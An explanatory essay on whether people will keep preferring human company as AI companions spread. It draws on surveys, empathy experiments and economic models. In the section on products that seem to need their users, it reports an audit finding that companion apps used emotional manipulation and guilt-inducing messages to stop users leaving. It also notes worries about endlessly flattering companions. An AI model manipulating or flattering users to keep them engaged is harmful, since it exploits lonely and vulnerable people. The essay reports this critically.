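# Will People Still Prefer Other People? AI Companions and the Future of Human Relationships

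## What the question is and how a preference can change across a population

An AI companion is an AI system that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies sell apps for this purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI, and many people use general assistants such as ChatGPT the same way. Most people still want other people as friends, partners and confidants. Whether that will last once a machine is cheap, patient and available at any hour depends partly on psychology. It also depends on who raises the next generation, who has children and who owns things, because a population's preferences can change even if nobody in it changes their mind.

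Two economists gave very different answers on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2026. Alex Imas, of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, suggested that someone who feels an almost moral aversion to handing their social life to a machine is likelier to find a mate and have children than someone content with a simulation. Natural selection might therefore make the preference for human company even stronger than it is now, though Imas called this a big question and declined to make a prediction. Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch, argued that people who never feel they have enough capital save more than others. In the long run those savers would own most of the wealth, and the economy would mostly serve what they want, whether or not that includes other people.

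Imas and Trammell could both be right. Imas was talking about what most people will want, and Trammell about whose wants will have influence. Nearly everyone could keep a preference while the few people who lack it own nearly everything.

Imas and Trammell came to the subject from a question about wages, and their terms reflect that. Imas uses "relational sector" for goods and services whose value depends partly on a human having provided them. A doctor's job belongs there if patients would pay extra for a human to deliver the diagnosis, even after software has taken over the rest of the work. Trammell's closest term is the "human-intrinsic good", which by its nature must come from a human, like a ballet performance. Friendship mostly falls outside both terms because friends don't charge each other. The "relational sphere" is a wider term for the part of life in which people want other people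 for their own sake, including friendship, love, family, care and community. A society could lose much of this without the loss showing up in wage statistics.

A preference for humans, in turn, means choosing a person over an AI for company, care or support because they are a person, even when the AI does the task as well. Suppose two patients both choose a human therapist while the chatbot gives bad advice. One wants better advice and will probably switch when the chatbot's advice improves. The other would stay with the therapist anyway, and only this patient has a preference for humans.

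### What people say, what they do and what they would endorse

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which are what people say they would choose, and revealed preferences, which are what their actual choices show. Neither is quite the same as what people would endorse if they knew the facts and had time to think.

Suppose a nurse tells a pollster one afternoon that friends are the people to talk to after a bad shift. That night the nurse gets home from a bad shift at midnight, when those friends are asleep, and types to ChatGPT for half an hour instead. By the end of the month this has become a habit, and the nurse talks to the friends less. The nurse might later wish the habit had never formed, or might decide that the friends had heard enough about the ward and that evenings with them are now more fun. The poll answer and the chat log would be the same in either case.

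The midnight choice is also weak evidence of what the nurse prefers, because only one of the two options was available. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* that people who want a human often turn to an AI because they are isolated, nobody is free, or they fear judgment. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* profiles Sara Megan Kay, who has an AI husband called Jack. Kay spent years looking for what she needed from the people in her life and didn't find it, yet she doubts that most people would choose AI over human connection. A researcher who looked only at Kay's behaviour would conclude that she prefers machines, which seems at best half right.

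Polls have a separate problem, since many ask about something related to preference instead of preference itself. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026) reports that Americans, on balance, think chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress. For loneliness, the margin was 39% to 19%, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026). This is an opinion about other people's chatbot use, and someone can hold it while using chatbots for the same reasons.

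A British survey comes closer. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) asked 2,002 adults in December 2025 about their use of chatbots, and asked a random subset how much they trusted various sources on personal relationships. About 90% of that subset trusted friends and family at least somewhat, compared with 38% for chatbots. Yet 31% of the people who used chatbots weekly turned to them for personal and emotional support at least occasionally. People can trust their friends more and still take a problem to a chatbot because it is available.

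What people would endorse on reflection is the hardest of these to measure. Asking takes patience, and a year of confiding in an AI may change the tastes a person uses to judge it. If that person is content, it is unclear whether the contentment is an informed judgment or another effect of the habit.

### Four routes of change

People's preferences can change within weeks as they learn from experience. Shi and colleagues, working with OpenAI, instructed 981 people to talk to an AI for five minutes a day over 28 days. Participants' preferences moved toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. This is an example of path dependence, in which a past choice or experience makes the same choice more likely next time. People don't have to seek out the first experience. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit community for AI companionship, where most members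 had found emotional support by accident while using a general chatbot for something else.

Children can also learn different values from the ones their parents hold. They pick up values from parents, other adults, peers and media, a process researchers call cultural transmission, and the mix changes as the world around them does. A population's preferences can shift this way without any individual changing their mind, but it takes decades, because a new cohort has to grow up and gradually outnumber the older ones. If everyone who turns 18 from now on felt differently about AI companions from everyone older, the newcomers would make up half of all adults in roughly thirty years.

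Selection by births is even slower. A value becomes more common when the people who hold it have more children who keep it. If two groups start at equal size, one has 10% more children per person than the other, and every child keeps the family's values, the ratio between the groups grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. The more fertile group needs between eleven and twelve generations, or about three centuries, to go from half of the population to three quarters. Real groups also lose some of their children to other ways of life, so retention, the share of a group's children who hold its values as adults, matters as much as the birth rate. A group that has 10% more children than a rival but loses 10% of them has no advantage if the rival keeps all of its own.

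Wealth can shift influence much faster, at a pace that depends on rates of return. In an idealised case, two people start with equal fortunes, and one spends each year's return while the other reinvests all of it. At 5% a year, the saver owns three quarters of their combined wealth after about 23 years. At 30%, a rate that Patel floated for investment in data centres, it takes little more than four. Trammell pointed out that a headline rate of 30% could mean less than it appears to, because the price of machines might be falling quickly relative to the things people want to consume, and that historically heirs have squandered great fortunes and foundations have spent them. Unlike the other routes, selection by wealth leaves the number of people who want human company unchanged. It changes how much their preference affects what firms produce and, so far as money buys political influence, the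 law.

Experience with AI could change the habits of a whole population well before differences in births changed the average preference much. So even if Imas is right about the direction of evolution, several generations might first live with a weaker preference for other people.

### How many people use AI companions

The best recent figures for the United States come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support or advice. Only 4% used them for companionship, according to the breakdown in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026).

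Other surveys give much higher numbers. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that 33% of 2,028 people had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, though just 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* describes a survey of 507 adults for George Mason University, in which 53.6% used chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs.

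Much of this spread comes from the wording of the questions. The AI Security Institute used a broad category that grouped companionship and emotional support with social interaction in general. Managing stress is broader still, since someone who asked for a breathing exercise before an exam could fairly answer yes. Recruitment also matters. Enock and Margetts drew their sample from an online panel in which 93% had used a chatbot, whereas a 2026 Ipsos study they cite found 58% among the British public. Much of the difference disappears when the figures are calculated as a share of users instead of all adults. One in ten American adults is about one in five American chatbot users, which is fairly close to the 31% of weekly users in the British panel. For adults as a whole, the Pew figure is probably the most reliable, because Pew recruits its panel at random and asked a narrow question.

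Dedicated companion apps have fewer users. Autonomy's *Me, Myself and AI* (2025) describes their products as artificial personas that run on large language models, often with human-like avatars, adjustable personalities and long-term memory. In Enock and Margetts's panel, 20.2% had tried one. Of those, nearly a third had done so only once or twice, and 7.6% used one daily, or about 1.5% of the whole sample. Appetizer Mobile's *AI companion apps bring in $120M in 2025* (2025) reports 220 million downloads worldwide by July 2025. The number of users is far lower, since one person can install several apps and soon delete them. Shi and colleagues put monthly active users in the tens of millions.

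Company records of what people type give different figures. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used software to classify about 1.1 million messages from consumer accounts. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role play for another 0.4%. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports a higher figure, about 6% of conversations, but its category covers anyone asking what to do in their own life, including about jobs and money. Relationships made up 12% of that group, or roughly 0.7% of all conversations. Shi and colleagues cite industry reports that put emotional support at about 3%. An earlier Anthropic study of what it called affective conversations used a different category, which included coaching and counselling as well as companionship and sexual role play.

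These small percentages are compatible with the surveys because they are shares of messages or conversations, while the surveys measure shares of people. Suppose a hundred users each send fifty messages a week, and ten of them each send ten personal messages. Then 10% of users seek support from the machine, but only 2% of messages are personal. Even a small share is a large number of messages. ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1.9% was around fifty million a day, and more than a billion people now use it, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). The true share may also be somewhat higher than the company's count, because Chatterji and colleagues left out users under 18 and deleted conversations, and people probably delete personal conversations more often than practical ones.

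Use is also a poor guide to attachment. In a US and UK survey that Axios reported, nearly 80% of 18- to 34-year-olds had some experience with chatbots for companionship. Emotional attachment was most common among 25- to 34-year-olds, but fewer than 10% of them felt a bond.

The American numbers vary most by age. In Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), the share who use chatbots for emotional support or advice falls from 20% among adults under 30 to 2% among those 65 and over. The share who use them for companionship falls from 7% to 1%. Young adults may keep these habits as they age, in which case the national average will rise as older people die. They may just as easily use chatbots more because they try new technology first and have more romantic turmoil to discuss, in which case today's 25-year-olds will drop the habit by 45. A survey from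 a single month cannot show which explanation is right.

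## The case that people will keep preferring people

People who expect machines to replace human workers often bring up horses. Cars and tractors replaced most working horses because most people who hired a horse cared about the result, such as getting to town, rather than the horse. Imas thinks the comparison fails for much of what people do for one another. A horse was an input, as Imas put it on Patel's podcast, so buyers could replace it with anything that gave the same result. But a person is sometimes part of the result, and removing the person then makes it less valuable. Imas adds that the argument about the economy holds only if this loss is large enough and occurs in enough jobs.

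In friendship and love, it clearly matters who the other person is. Someone who misses their sister wants to talk to her in particular, so on this view an AI doesn't compete with her, however witty or patient it becomes. Most of the evidence, though, comes from markets and laboratories, and much of it concerns paintings by strangers rather than close relationships.

### Art and other things people buy

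Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid real money for art prints. Some bidders learned that a person had made the print and others that AI had. The researchers also varied the number of copies, from a single print to 500. Imas writes in *What will be scarce?* that being one of a kind added 44% to the value of human-made work and 21% to the value of AI-made work. On the podcast, Imas said uniqueness made no difference to the value of AI-made work, but by either account it added much less than it did to human-made work.

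These percentages measure a premium for exclusivity, not a premium for human work. Bidders also valued the person's print much more highly than the AI's when only one copy existed. Imas's explanation is that a single print feels like a connection with one artist and 500 copies dilute that connection, while an AI picture seems reproducible however few copies exist.

People may also value human-made art because others can't have it. In an earlier experiment by Imas and Kristof Madarász, buyers were willing to pay roughly twice as much when they learned that a random subset of people would be unable to get the product. The buyers were anonymous, so they weren't showing off. They seem to have just liked having something that others couldn't. That taste could keep human-made art expensive, but it is a poor guide to whether people will want human friends.

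Other researchers keep the work the same and change only what people believe about its origin. The review in *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that people liked a painting less when it was labeled AI-made, and rated it lower in beauty, profundity and worth. The labels had this effect even when participants said they couldn't tell AI work from human work. ProMarket (2026) reports a similar pattern in music, where listeners enjoyed AI songs and even preferred them until they learned the source. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) found a similar drop for creative writing and linked it to perceived authenticity. The drop persisted through several interventions meant to reduce it.

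A preference for human work could come from a dislike of AI or from a fondness for what people make. The dislike might wear off as people get used to AI, but the fondness could outlast any improvement in the technology. Yunhao Zhang and a colleague found a fondness for human work but no dislike of AI, according to MIT Sloan. Columbia Business School describes experiments with 28 images, half of them lesser-known works by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol and half AI imitations. Participants valued AI-labelled art 62% less in one exercise, but the premium for human work appeared only when they saw the two kinds side by side. That premium might therefore shrink if AI work becomes so common that few people make the comparison.

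People are also less loyal with their money than with their opinions. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, compared readers' assessments of AI-labelled writing with what they would pay for it. Many consumers "seem unwilling to put their money where their beliefs are", as the pair put it in a summary quoted by Porter (2025), in *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?*

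Human-made 3D models sell better than AI-generated ones on CGTrader, an online marketplace. Fortune (2026) reports that AI-generated models made up one in six uploads but brought in only $1 of every $90 in revenue. They accounted for 2.6% of sales, so they sold for less than half the average price. But the customers are architects, video producers and game designers who need a model that works, and they may have been avoiding clumsy models regardless of who or what made them.

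### Sympathy from a person

People seem to value comfort more when they believe it comes from a person. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) summarises two experiments in which participants described something painful from their own lives and received a reply from an AI or a person, with a label that could be true or false. Yin and colleagues (2024) found that AI replies made people feel more heard than human ones, as long as the recipients believed that a person had written them. Rubin and colleagues (2025) also found that the same kind of message seemed less empathic with an AI label. Participants thought an AI neither shared their feelings nor cared about helping. They were also willing to wait significantly longer for a human reply when they could have had an AI reply immediately.

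The label seems to matter less to onlookers. In their first experiment, Festor and colleagues asked 641 people to rate relationship advice, half of it written by people and half by OpenAI's GPT-4. The AI's advice averaged 4.02 out of 5 for overall quality, against 3.58 for the human advice. An AI label lowered the average for the AI's advice from 4.13 to 3.91, but the overall effect of labels did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) found that readers rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones even when they knew who had written each. Readers also rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders.

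Those readers were judging messages meant for somebody else. Someone can admire the wording of a condolence letter to a stranger without caring whether the writer is sorry, but may care a great deal when the letter is addressed to them. This difference doesn't explain every result, since Festor and colleagues also cite a study of general advice in which readers' preference for ChatGPT shrank once they knew the source.

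Most research of this kind has assigned people a source of support, but Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let them choose in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. In the first of four studies, 152 participants imagined 20 situations, such as visiting their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked from a deck marked "human" or one marked "AI" and received a reply from that source. Undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies, and ChatGPT had written the others.

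Participants chose the human deck more often, but when they chose the AI, they rated its replies more highly and thought more effort had gone into them. The researchers found the same pattern in two samples of about 195 students. The human replies in the second were selected for quality, and some came from crisis responders. The pattern appeared again in a fourth study, where people sought empathy for their own experiences.

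This is some of the best evidence that people prefer humans in the strict sense, because they chose a person even though they rated the AI's replies higher. They also had many rounds to sample both decks. But people who already liked AI were probably more likely to pick it, which would inflate its ratings. The human replies also arrived as quickly as the AI's and cost nothing to choose, whereas a nurse who gets home at midnight may have no one awake to talk to.

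### What only a person can give

People's preference for other people is more likely to last if it rests on real differences between people and machines than if it rests on habit. One difference is that friends need help too. Part of having a friend is driving them to hospital or taking their call after an argument, whereas the user of an AI that needs nothing can only receive help.

A friend who comes over for the evening also gives up the chance to be elsewhere, which is evidence that they care. An AI can hold a million conversations at once, so its attention to one user takes nothing from the others. In *Someday we will all be artists*, Imas makes a similar point about art, borrowed from the writer Séb Krier. If a person spends 40 hours on something a robot could make in four seconds, the buyer may be paying for the 40 hours. This might explain why Wenger and colleagues' participants credited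 the AI with more effort and still chose humans. People may care less about the effort visible in a paragraph than about whether someone gave up part of their day to write it.

People have a limited number of evenings because they die. Friends of the same age tend to lose their parents and get bad knees at about the same time. Someone with a frightening diagnosis may want to talk to a person who will have to face one too.

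People also want the respect of their peers, and a machine may be poorly suited to give that respect or compete for it. One commenter on the online essay *We probably won't just play status games with each other after AGI* noted that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, doesn't have high status among chess players. The commenter expected people to bar AIs from status contests, much as sports separate competitors by weight.

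The essay makes the opposite case. It asks readers to imagine discovering that their closest friend was a robot, and predicts that most would go on caring about the friend. That seems right, but the robot in the story has presumably had a life of its own, with other friends and the option of leaving. The example suggests that people could love a machine like that, not that they would settle for a product designed to please them. Another commenter doubted that training could close the gap, because an AI trained to seem independent would be doing so for its user's benefit. A future AI with needs and limited time could perhaps reciprocate and give something up to be with someone, but it is harder to see how it could share a human lifespan.

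### How a mild taste can dominate spending

So far the argument has needed people to care a lot about human company. Trammell showed that a slight taste for it could be enough to dominate what they spend. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell describes a consumer whose satisfaction, u, depends on the quantity of machine-made goods, K, and of human service, L:

u(K,L) = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

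Machine-made goods can never add more than 10 points of satisfaction, and human service can never add more than 1. Someone with unlimited machine-made goods and no human service would have 10 of the 11 possible points. Both goods and service have diminishing returns, since an extra unit of machine-made goods adds 10e^(−K) to satisfaction and an extra unit of human service adds e^(−L).

Prices in a competitive market settle in proportion to these two amounts, because otherwise buyers could gain by moving money from one good to the other. Spending is price times quantity, so the ratio of spending on machine-made goods to spending on human service is 10K·e^(−K) to L·e^(−L). The shares below assume that human service stays at one unit per person while the machines multiply.

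| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Share of spending that goes to human service |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Between the last two rows the quantity of machine-made goods doubles, but the value of an extra unit falls by a factor of about 150, so total spending on them collapses. Trammell notes that the same thing happens with any formula in which satisfaction from machine-made goods rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling.

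Human service is also a luxury in this example. When there are five units of machine-made goods per person, someone with less than about 38% of the average budget buys no human service, while an extremely rich person spends roughly five sixths of their money on it.

In the last row, human service takes 99% of spending but provides only about 6% of the consumer's satisfaction. Spending shares mostly reflect what is scarce. A society could spend nearly all its money on human performers and carers while getting most of its enjoyment from machines, so such spending wouldn't show that people cared about one another more than about their AIs. Trammell also doubts that the relational sector will come to dominate spending, partly because time spent on human service is time away from increasingly good alternatives.

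Imas relies more on history. About 40% of American workers were in farming in 1900, compared with fewer than 2% today. Food became cheap, but people could eat only so much of it, so they spent the savings on other things. Imas cites an estimate by the economists Danial Lashkari, Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri that rising incomes account for over 75% of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices for the rest. Rich households' spending may therefore indicate how others will spend as their incomes rise. In a 2022 US survey, the top fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the bottom fifth, but the ratio was much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education.

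These figures are only indirect evidence about friendship and love. A diner may be paying for the food, and a parent who hires a tutor may just want better marks in maths. Until recently, hiring a human was the only way to get either. The survey leaves out friendship because nobody pays for it. A higher income doesn't add hours in the evening to see friends, and a household that spends heavily on therapists and personal trainers could have more friends than its neighbours or fewer.

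Trammell raised a different objection in the comments on Imas's essay. The rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. People today are hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet performers still receive only a tiny share of total spending, because inventors kept creating other things to buy. What billionaires buy today may therefore be of little use in predicting what ordinary people will buy once they are as rich and have better alternatives.

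Imas replied that performers were the wrong example because care, education, hospitality and therapy are far bigger fields. As software takes over the paperwork in these jobs, Imas argued, the human part will become the main thing customers pay for. Imas also rejected the medieval comparison, because medieval nobles had no automated substitutes to turn down, whereas rich people today can choose from a huge range of machine-made goods and still tend to choose human services. Imas claimed only that labour's share of the economy would remain substantial, not that it would hold steady.

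Trammell granted that if medicine and coffee are partly relational, spending on relational goods may have risen. But Trammell stood by the point about billionaires, which seems right, because today's rich have only had the chance to turn down the machines that exist now, and the AI companions of 2050 may be different.

### Whether the taste would survive better machines

The essay on status games attributes people's reluctance to befriend AIs to the limits of current systems, such as poor long-term memory, and predicts that it will fade as those limits go. One commenter disagreed, arguing that the public rejected nuclear power out of disgust at radiation even where it was better than the alternatives. Disgust can last, but a preference for people based only on disgust at machines would be a poor version of the preference Imas has in mind.

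Some of people's reluctance to have relationships with AI may be embarrassment. Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026), in *Demand for Conversational AI*, asked 1,989 people online how interested they were in using conversational AI for different purposes. Practical uses came first and romance last, and offering the AI for free raised interest less for relationships than for other purposes. Participants also thought other people were more interested than they were, and this gap was largest for the least popular purposes. Ash and colleagues conclude that stigma keeps people from admitting some of their interest. Stigma can weaken quickly once enough people admit to the same habit, and the stated preference for humans would then weaken too.

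Imas finds more hope in the history of painting. Photography took over recording what people looked like, and many portrait painters lost their livelihoods. Painters turned to what a camera couldn't do, and Impressionism and Cubism followed. Friendship might change in a similar way if AIs took over giving advice and listening to midnight complaints, and friends were left to do what only a friend can. But it may be hard to separate that from the everyday help, because people often become close by helping each other with ordinary problems.

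Evidence about art may also not apply well to companionship. A buyer rarely knows the painter, so a label saying whether a person or an AI made the work supplies most of what the buyer knows about the maker. In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, participants typically spent about nine minutes on the whole task and never spoke to the source of the advice. Someone who has talked to the same AI companion every night for a year also knows that it is a machine, but can weigh that against a year of conversations.

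## The case that AI companions will weaken the preference

People could see less of one another even if they still value one another. This could happen if an AI companion is the easier choice on enough evenings that people lose the habits that keep friendships going, even if it is no better a friend than a person. After a few years they might also stop minding the loss, and then the preference itself would have weakened.

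### Attachment to a machine

Attachment theory holds that stress or discomfort triggers an innate drive to seek out someone who seems reliable and protective. Psychologists first described this drive in infants and their carers, and later in adults, pet owners and fans of celebrities. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that users of AI companions show all four established markers of an attachment bond.

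One marker of attachment is proximity maintenance, the wish to stay close. In one set of interviews, 14 Replika users described talking to the app every day, for minutes or hours, and some kept it open while they worked. In a survey, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. Another marker is separation distress. Replika users' Reddit posts showed more sadness and loss after the company removed erotic role play than ChatGPT users' posts did when OpenAI moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, though less than a beloved pet.

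An attachment figure is also a safe haven, a source of comfort in distress. De Freitas cites experiments in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as a human stranger did, and more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal. The relief returned each day for a week but didn't build up. The last marker is a secure base, which gives someone the confidence to go off and do other things. De Freitas concedes that the evidence for this is thinner. The main example is a six-week study in which students who used a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university.

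De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper" attachment objects because other objects of attachment have only some of their features. A dog is always available and never judges, but it can't tell its owner that it understands. A friend can, but is sometimes asleep or disapproving. An AI companion appears to offer all of this at once. *Falling In Love With AI* (2026) similarly compares companions to ridiculously delicious food, which stimulates evolved appetites more strongly than anything in nature. It also reports that some psychologists worry about a "spoiler effect", in which a flattering companion that asks for nothing leaves people less willing to put up with human partners.

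A list of features doesn't show how much each one matters, though, and this list leaves out touch and a shared past. The measurements support a weaker claim, that companions beat other technologies and roughly match a stranger, and even that is uncertain. In another study De Freitas cites, daily texting with a random human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a companion, although the human pairs had met briefly in person first. The survey on closeness covered active Replika users, and people who felt nothing for their companion had presumably stopped using it. ChatGPT users ranked their assistant below every human relationship.

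Researchers also disagree about what they are measuring. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, notes that addiction to social chatbots has no official clinical diagnosis. Many researchers therefore adapt criteria from internet, social media or gaming addiction. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 users in which researchers used their own questionnaire and found light to moderate dependence in 76%. The figure may be that high mainly because of how the questionnaire measures dependence.

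A newer scale avoids part of this problem. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* reports that Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed it with 1,259 people. It separates emotional closeness from social substitution, which means using AI in place of human contact. A widower could feel very close to an AI companion and still see his friends as often as before. Evidence of attachment alone can't distinguish him from someone who feels just as close to a companion but has stopped calling friends.

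### Products that seem to need their users

Developers can make an AI seem to need help, which weakens the argument that people will still prefer friends because friends need help and an AI needs nothing. People have a caregiving system alongside the attachment system, and it moves them to protect anyone who seems distressed. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion apps, which found that all five used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave. One companion's message read, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Another's described grabbing the user's wrist. Such tactics significantly increased engagement in a sample of the general population.

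De Freitas argues that users who leave give up a source of comfort and also abandon a companion that seems to be suffering. Users give the app care that they might have given a neighbour. Older people who have lost family or pets may be especially susceptible, since they have fewer others to look after.

Knowing that a companion is a program doesn't always stop users from worrying about it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) reprints a Reddit post by a Replika user who knew this and still worried about what would happen to the companion if the user could no longer log in. Other users describe guilt at deleting an account or leaving it idle. Knox and colleagues connect this guilt to the lack of a natural endpoint. Human friendships fade when someone moves away and end when someone dies, but a companion can continue for as long as its maker runs the servers.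 Programming it to die isn't a simple solution. Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, died of neglect, which upset the children who owned them. In some later versions, the pet grew up, found a partner and left home, which was a kinder ending.

Companies have reasons to avoid ending these relationships, even kindly. Companion apps typically earn more the longer users stay engaged, so companies have little reason to encourage those users to spend time with other people. Knox and colleagues point out that the developers of XiaoIce, which has had over 660 million users, explicitly optimised it for engagement. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* notes that some chatbots let users unlock new abilities by coming back more often. Research presented at a 2026 conference suggests that design is partly to blame for addictive use, according to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your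 AI chatbot?* (2026).

Still, Knox and colleagues offer their causal links as hypotheses to test. De Freitas's idea about redirected care is also a prediction. It holds that guilt and a sense of responsibility should explain some of the time lost to companions, even after accounting for attachment. Firms can also design companions for goals other than maximising use. The companion robot ElliQ prompts older users to contact the people they love, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. A flat subscription also weakens the motive to maximise hours, because heavy users pay the same as light users but cost more to serve. And many people try the apps once or twice and stop.

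### Sympathy at two in the morning

People who confide in an AI may just want a kind reply when nobody else is awake, and most are probably not in love with it. Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Association for Psychological Science that an AI is always available, never tired and always patient.

The replies are also good. Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Empathy*, reviewed experiments that compared empathic messages from AI with messages from people. Shi and colleagues report the review's estimate of AI's advantage in short replies as a Cohen's d of 0.55. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, give it as 0.54 on a nearly identical measure and report that all 19 effects in the analysis favoured AI.

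Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average:

d = (average AI rating − average human rating) / standard deviation

If both sets of ratings follow bell curves of the same width, a d of 0.55 means the average AI reply is rated higher than about 71% of human replies. If someone picked one reply of each kind at random, the AI's would be rated higher about 65% of the time. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' own data, human replies averaged 3.71 for empathy and those of three AI models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20, which corresponds to a d of about 0.4. A user could easily miss an advantage of this size in a single exchange.

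AI replies seem to do well partly because they follow a formula. They usually paraphrase the problem and validate the feelings, then move on to advice or information. One such template fit 83% to 90% of the AI replies in Gueorguieva and colleagues' main sample and 60% to 83% in a second sample. Human replies varied more. The AI models in the main sample never mentioned an experience of their own, but 17% of the hired human writers did, and so did 68% of the Reddit commenters in the second sample. People may like the formula less after reading it a hundred times, and it lacks the personal experience that someone who has been through a divorce can offer a friend.

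These ratings also come from unusual conditions. Shi and colleagues point out that most participants didn't know who had written the replies and couldn't choose the source. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026) reports a similar pattern in medicine, with 13 of 15 studies favouring AI, but the judges included medical students and stand-ins for patients. Labelling replies as AI-written lowers their ratings, and the participants Wenger and colleagues studied still chose people more often than AI.

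Fear of judgement may matter more than how well the AI writes. Shi and colleagues asked 1,894 people what they expected from sharing an emotional experience with a human and with an AI. They expected the human to be much more judgemental (d = 0.71), but also more supportive (d = 0.43). They expected the AI to be slightly better at keeping a secret and about as good at giving advice. Expected support and expected judgement both strongly predicted which one people chose. In the two larger studies, however, the human was a stranger, so the answers don't show how people would choose between a chatbot and a friend who already knows them well.

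Praise from a listener who never judges can mean less than praise from a friend, who might have withheld it. Ong worries that an AI built to make people feel understood will rarely tell them they are wrong. Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, fears that constant affirmation could draw some users away from people who might correct them.

The argument that AI companions are always available is harder to answer. Rubin, Li and colleagues found in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* that people will sometimes wait for a human reply, but an experimenter can make sure that reply arrives. A friend with a newborn may not answer for days, and by then the problem has passed and the person has already discussed it with a chatbot.

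### The cost of an evening

Human company also takes time, and Trammell thinks this could undo the economic argument for its survival. The Forethought essay that shows how a mild taste for human service could dominate spending goes on to change one assumption. In the first model, people could enjoy machine-made goods and human service side by side. In the second, they have to divide their time between the two:

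u = (1 − L)N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

L is the share of a person's time spent with a human, from 0 to 1. K is the quantity of machine-made goods and N is their quality. Someone who spends all their time with people gets a satisfaction of 1. Someone who spends none gets N(1 − e^(−K)), which we can call A. The formula then becomes:

u = A + L(1 − A)

The best choice is to spend all one's time with people if A is below 1, because each extra minute with them raises satisfaction, and no time with them if A is above 1, because each extra minute then lowers it.

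Suppose K is 3, so that 1 − e^(−K) is about 0.95. At a quality of 1, A is 0.95 and the person spends every hour with people. If quality rises by a tenth, A becomes about 1.05 and the person spends every hour with machines. Human company is worth as much as before, but the person gives it up for something slightly better, so making it free would change nothing. Adding more machines of the old quality could not have caused this, because A stays below 1 for any K when N is 1.

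Trammell compares this to riders who prefer Waymo's driverless cars and wouldn't take an Uber even if it were free. Trammell also cites Yanagimoto's argument that birth rates are falling partly because raising a child takes time, and other ways to spend that time keep improving while raising a child is only about as much fun as it ever was.

The sudden switch comes from treating the tenth hour with a friend as worth as much as the first. If the value of time with people is 2√L instead of L, the first hours matter most. The person then adds time with people until another minute with them is worth the same as another minute with an AI, which happens when 1/√L = A. Once A passes 1, the best share of time to spend with people is 1/A².

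| Value of the machine alternative (A) | Time with people in Trammell's model | Time with people if the first hours matter most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 0% | 83% |
| 2 | 0% | 25% |
| 4 | 0% | 6% |

Under this assumption, people never give up human company altogether, but they may end up with very little of it. This version of the worry seems more believable than one in which nobody has friends.

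Both versions fit friendship only in part, because time with machines does not always replace time with people. The nurse who types to ChatGPT at midnight takes no time from friends who are asleep, and someone who talks to an AI instead of watching television may see friends just as often. Two people can also spend an evening playing a game that an AI runs for them. Trammell accepts that technology can improve human company, as good sound equipment improves concerts, but expects it to improve robot-made experiences at least as much once robots are functionally indistinguishable from people.

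A bigger difficulty is that people don't consume friendship by the hour. Old friends who meet only four times a year may still be the first to visit each other in hospital. This helps friendship survive competition, but someone who chooses the better option each evening may find after five years that a friendship has lapsed, without ever having decided to end it. The model also counts only one person's enjoyment. People visit a sick father because he needs them, however good the entertainment at home is.

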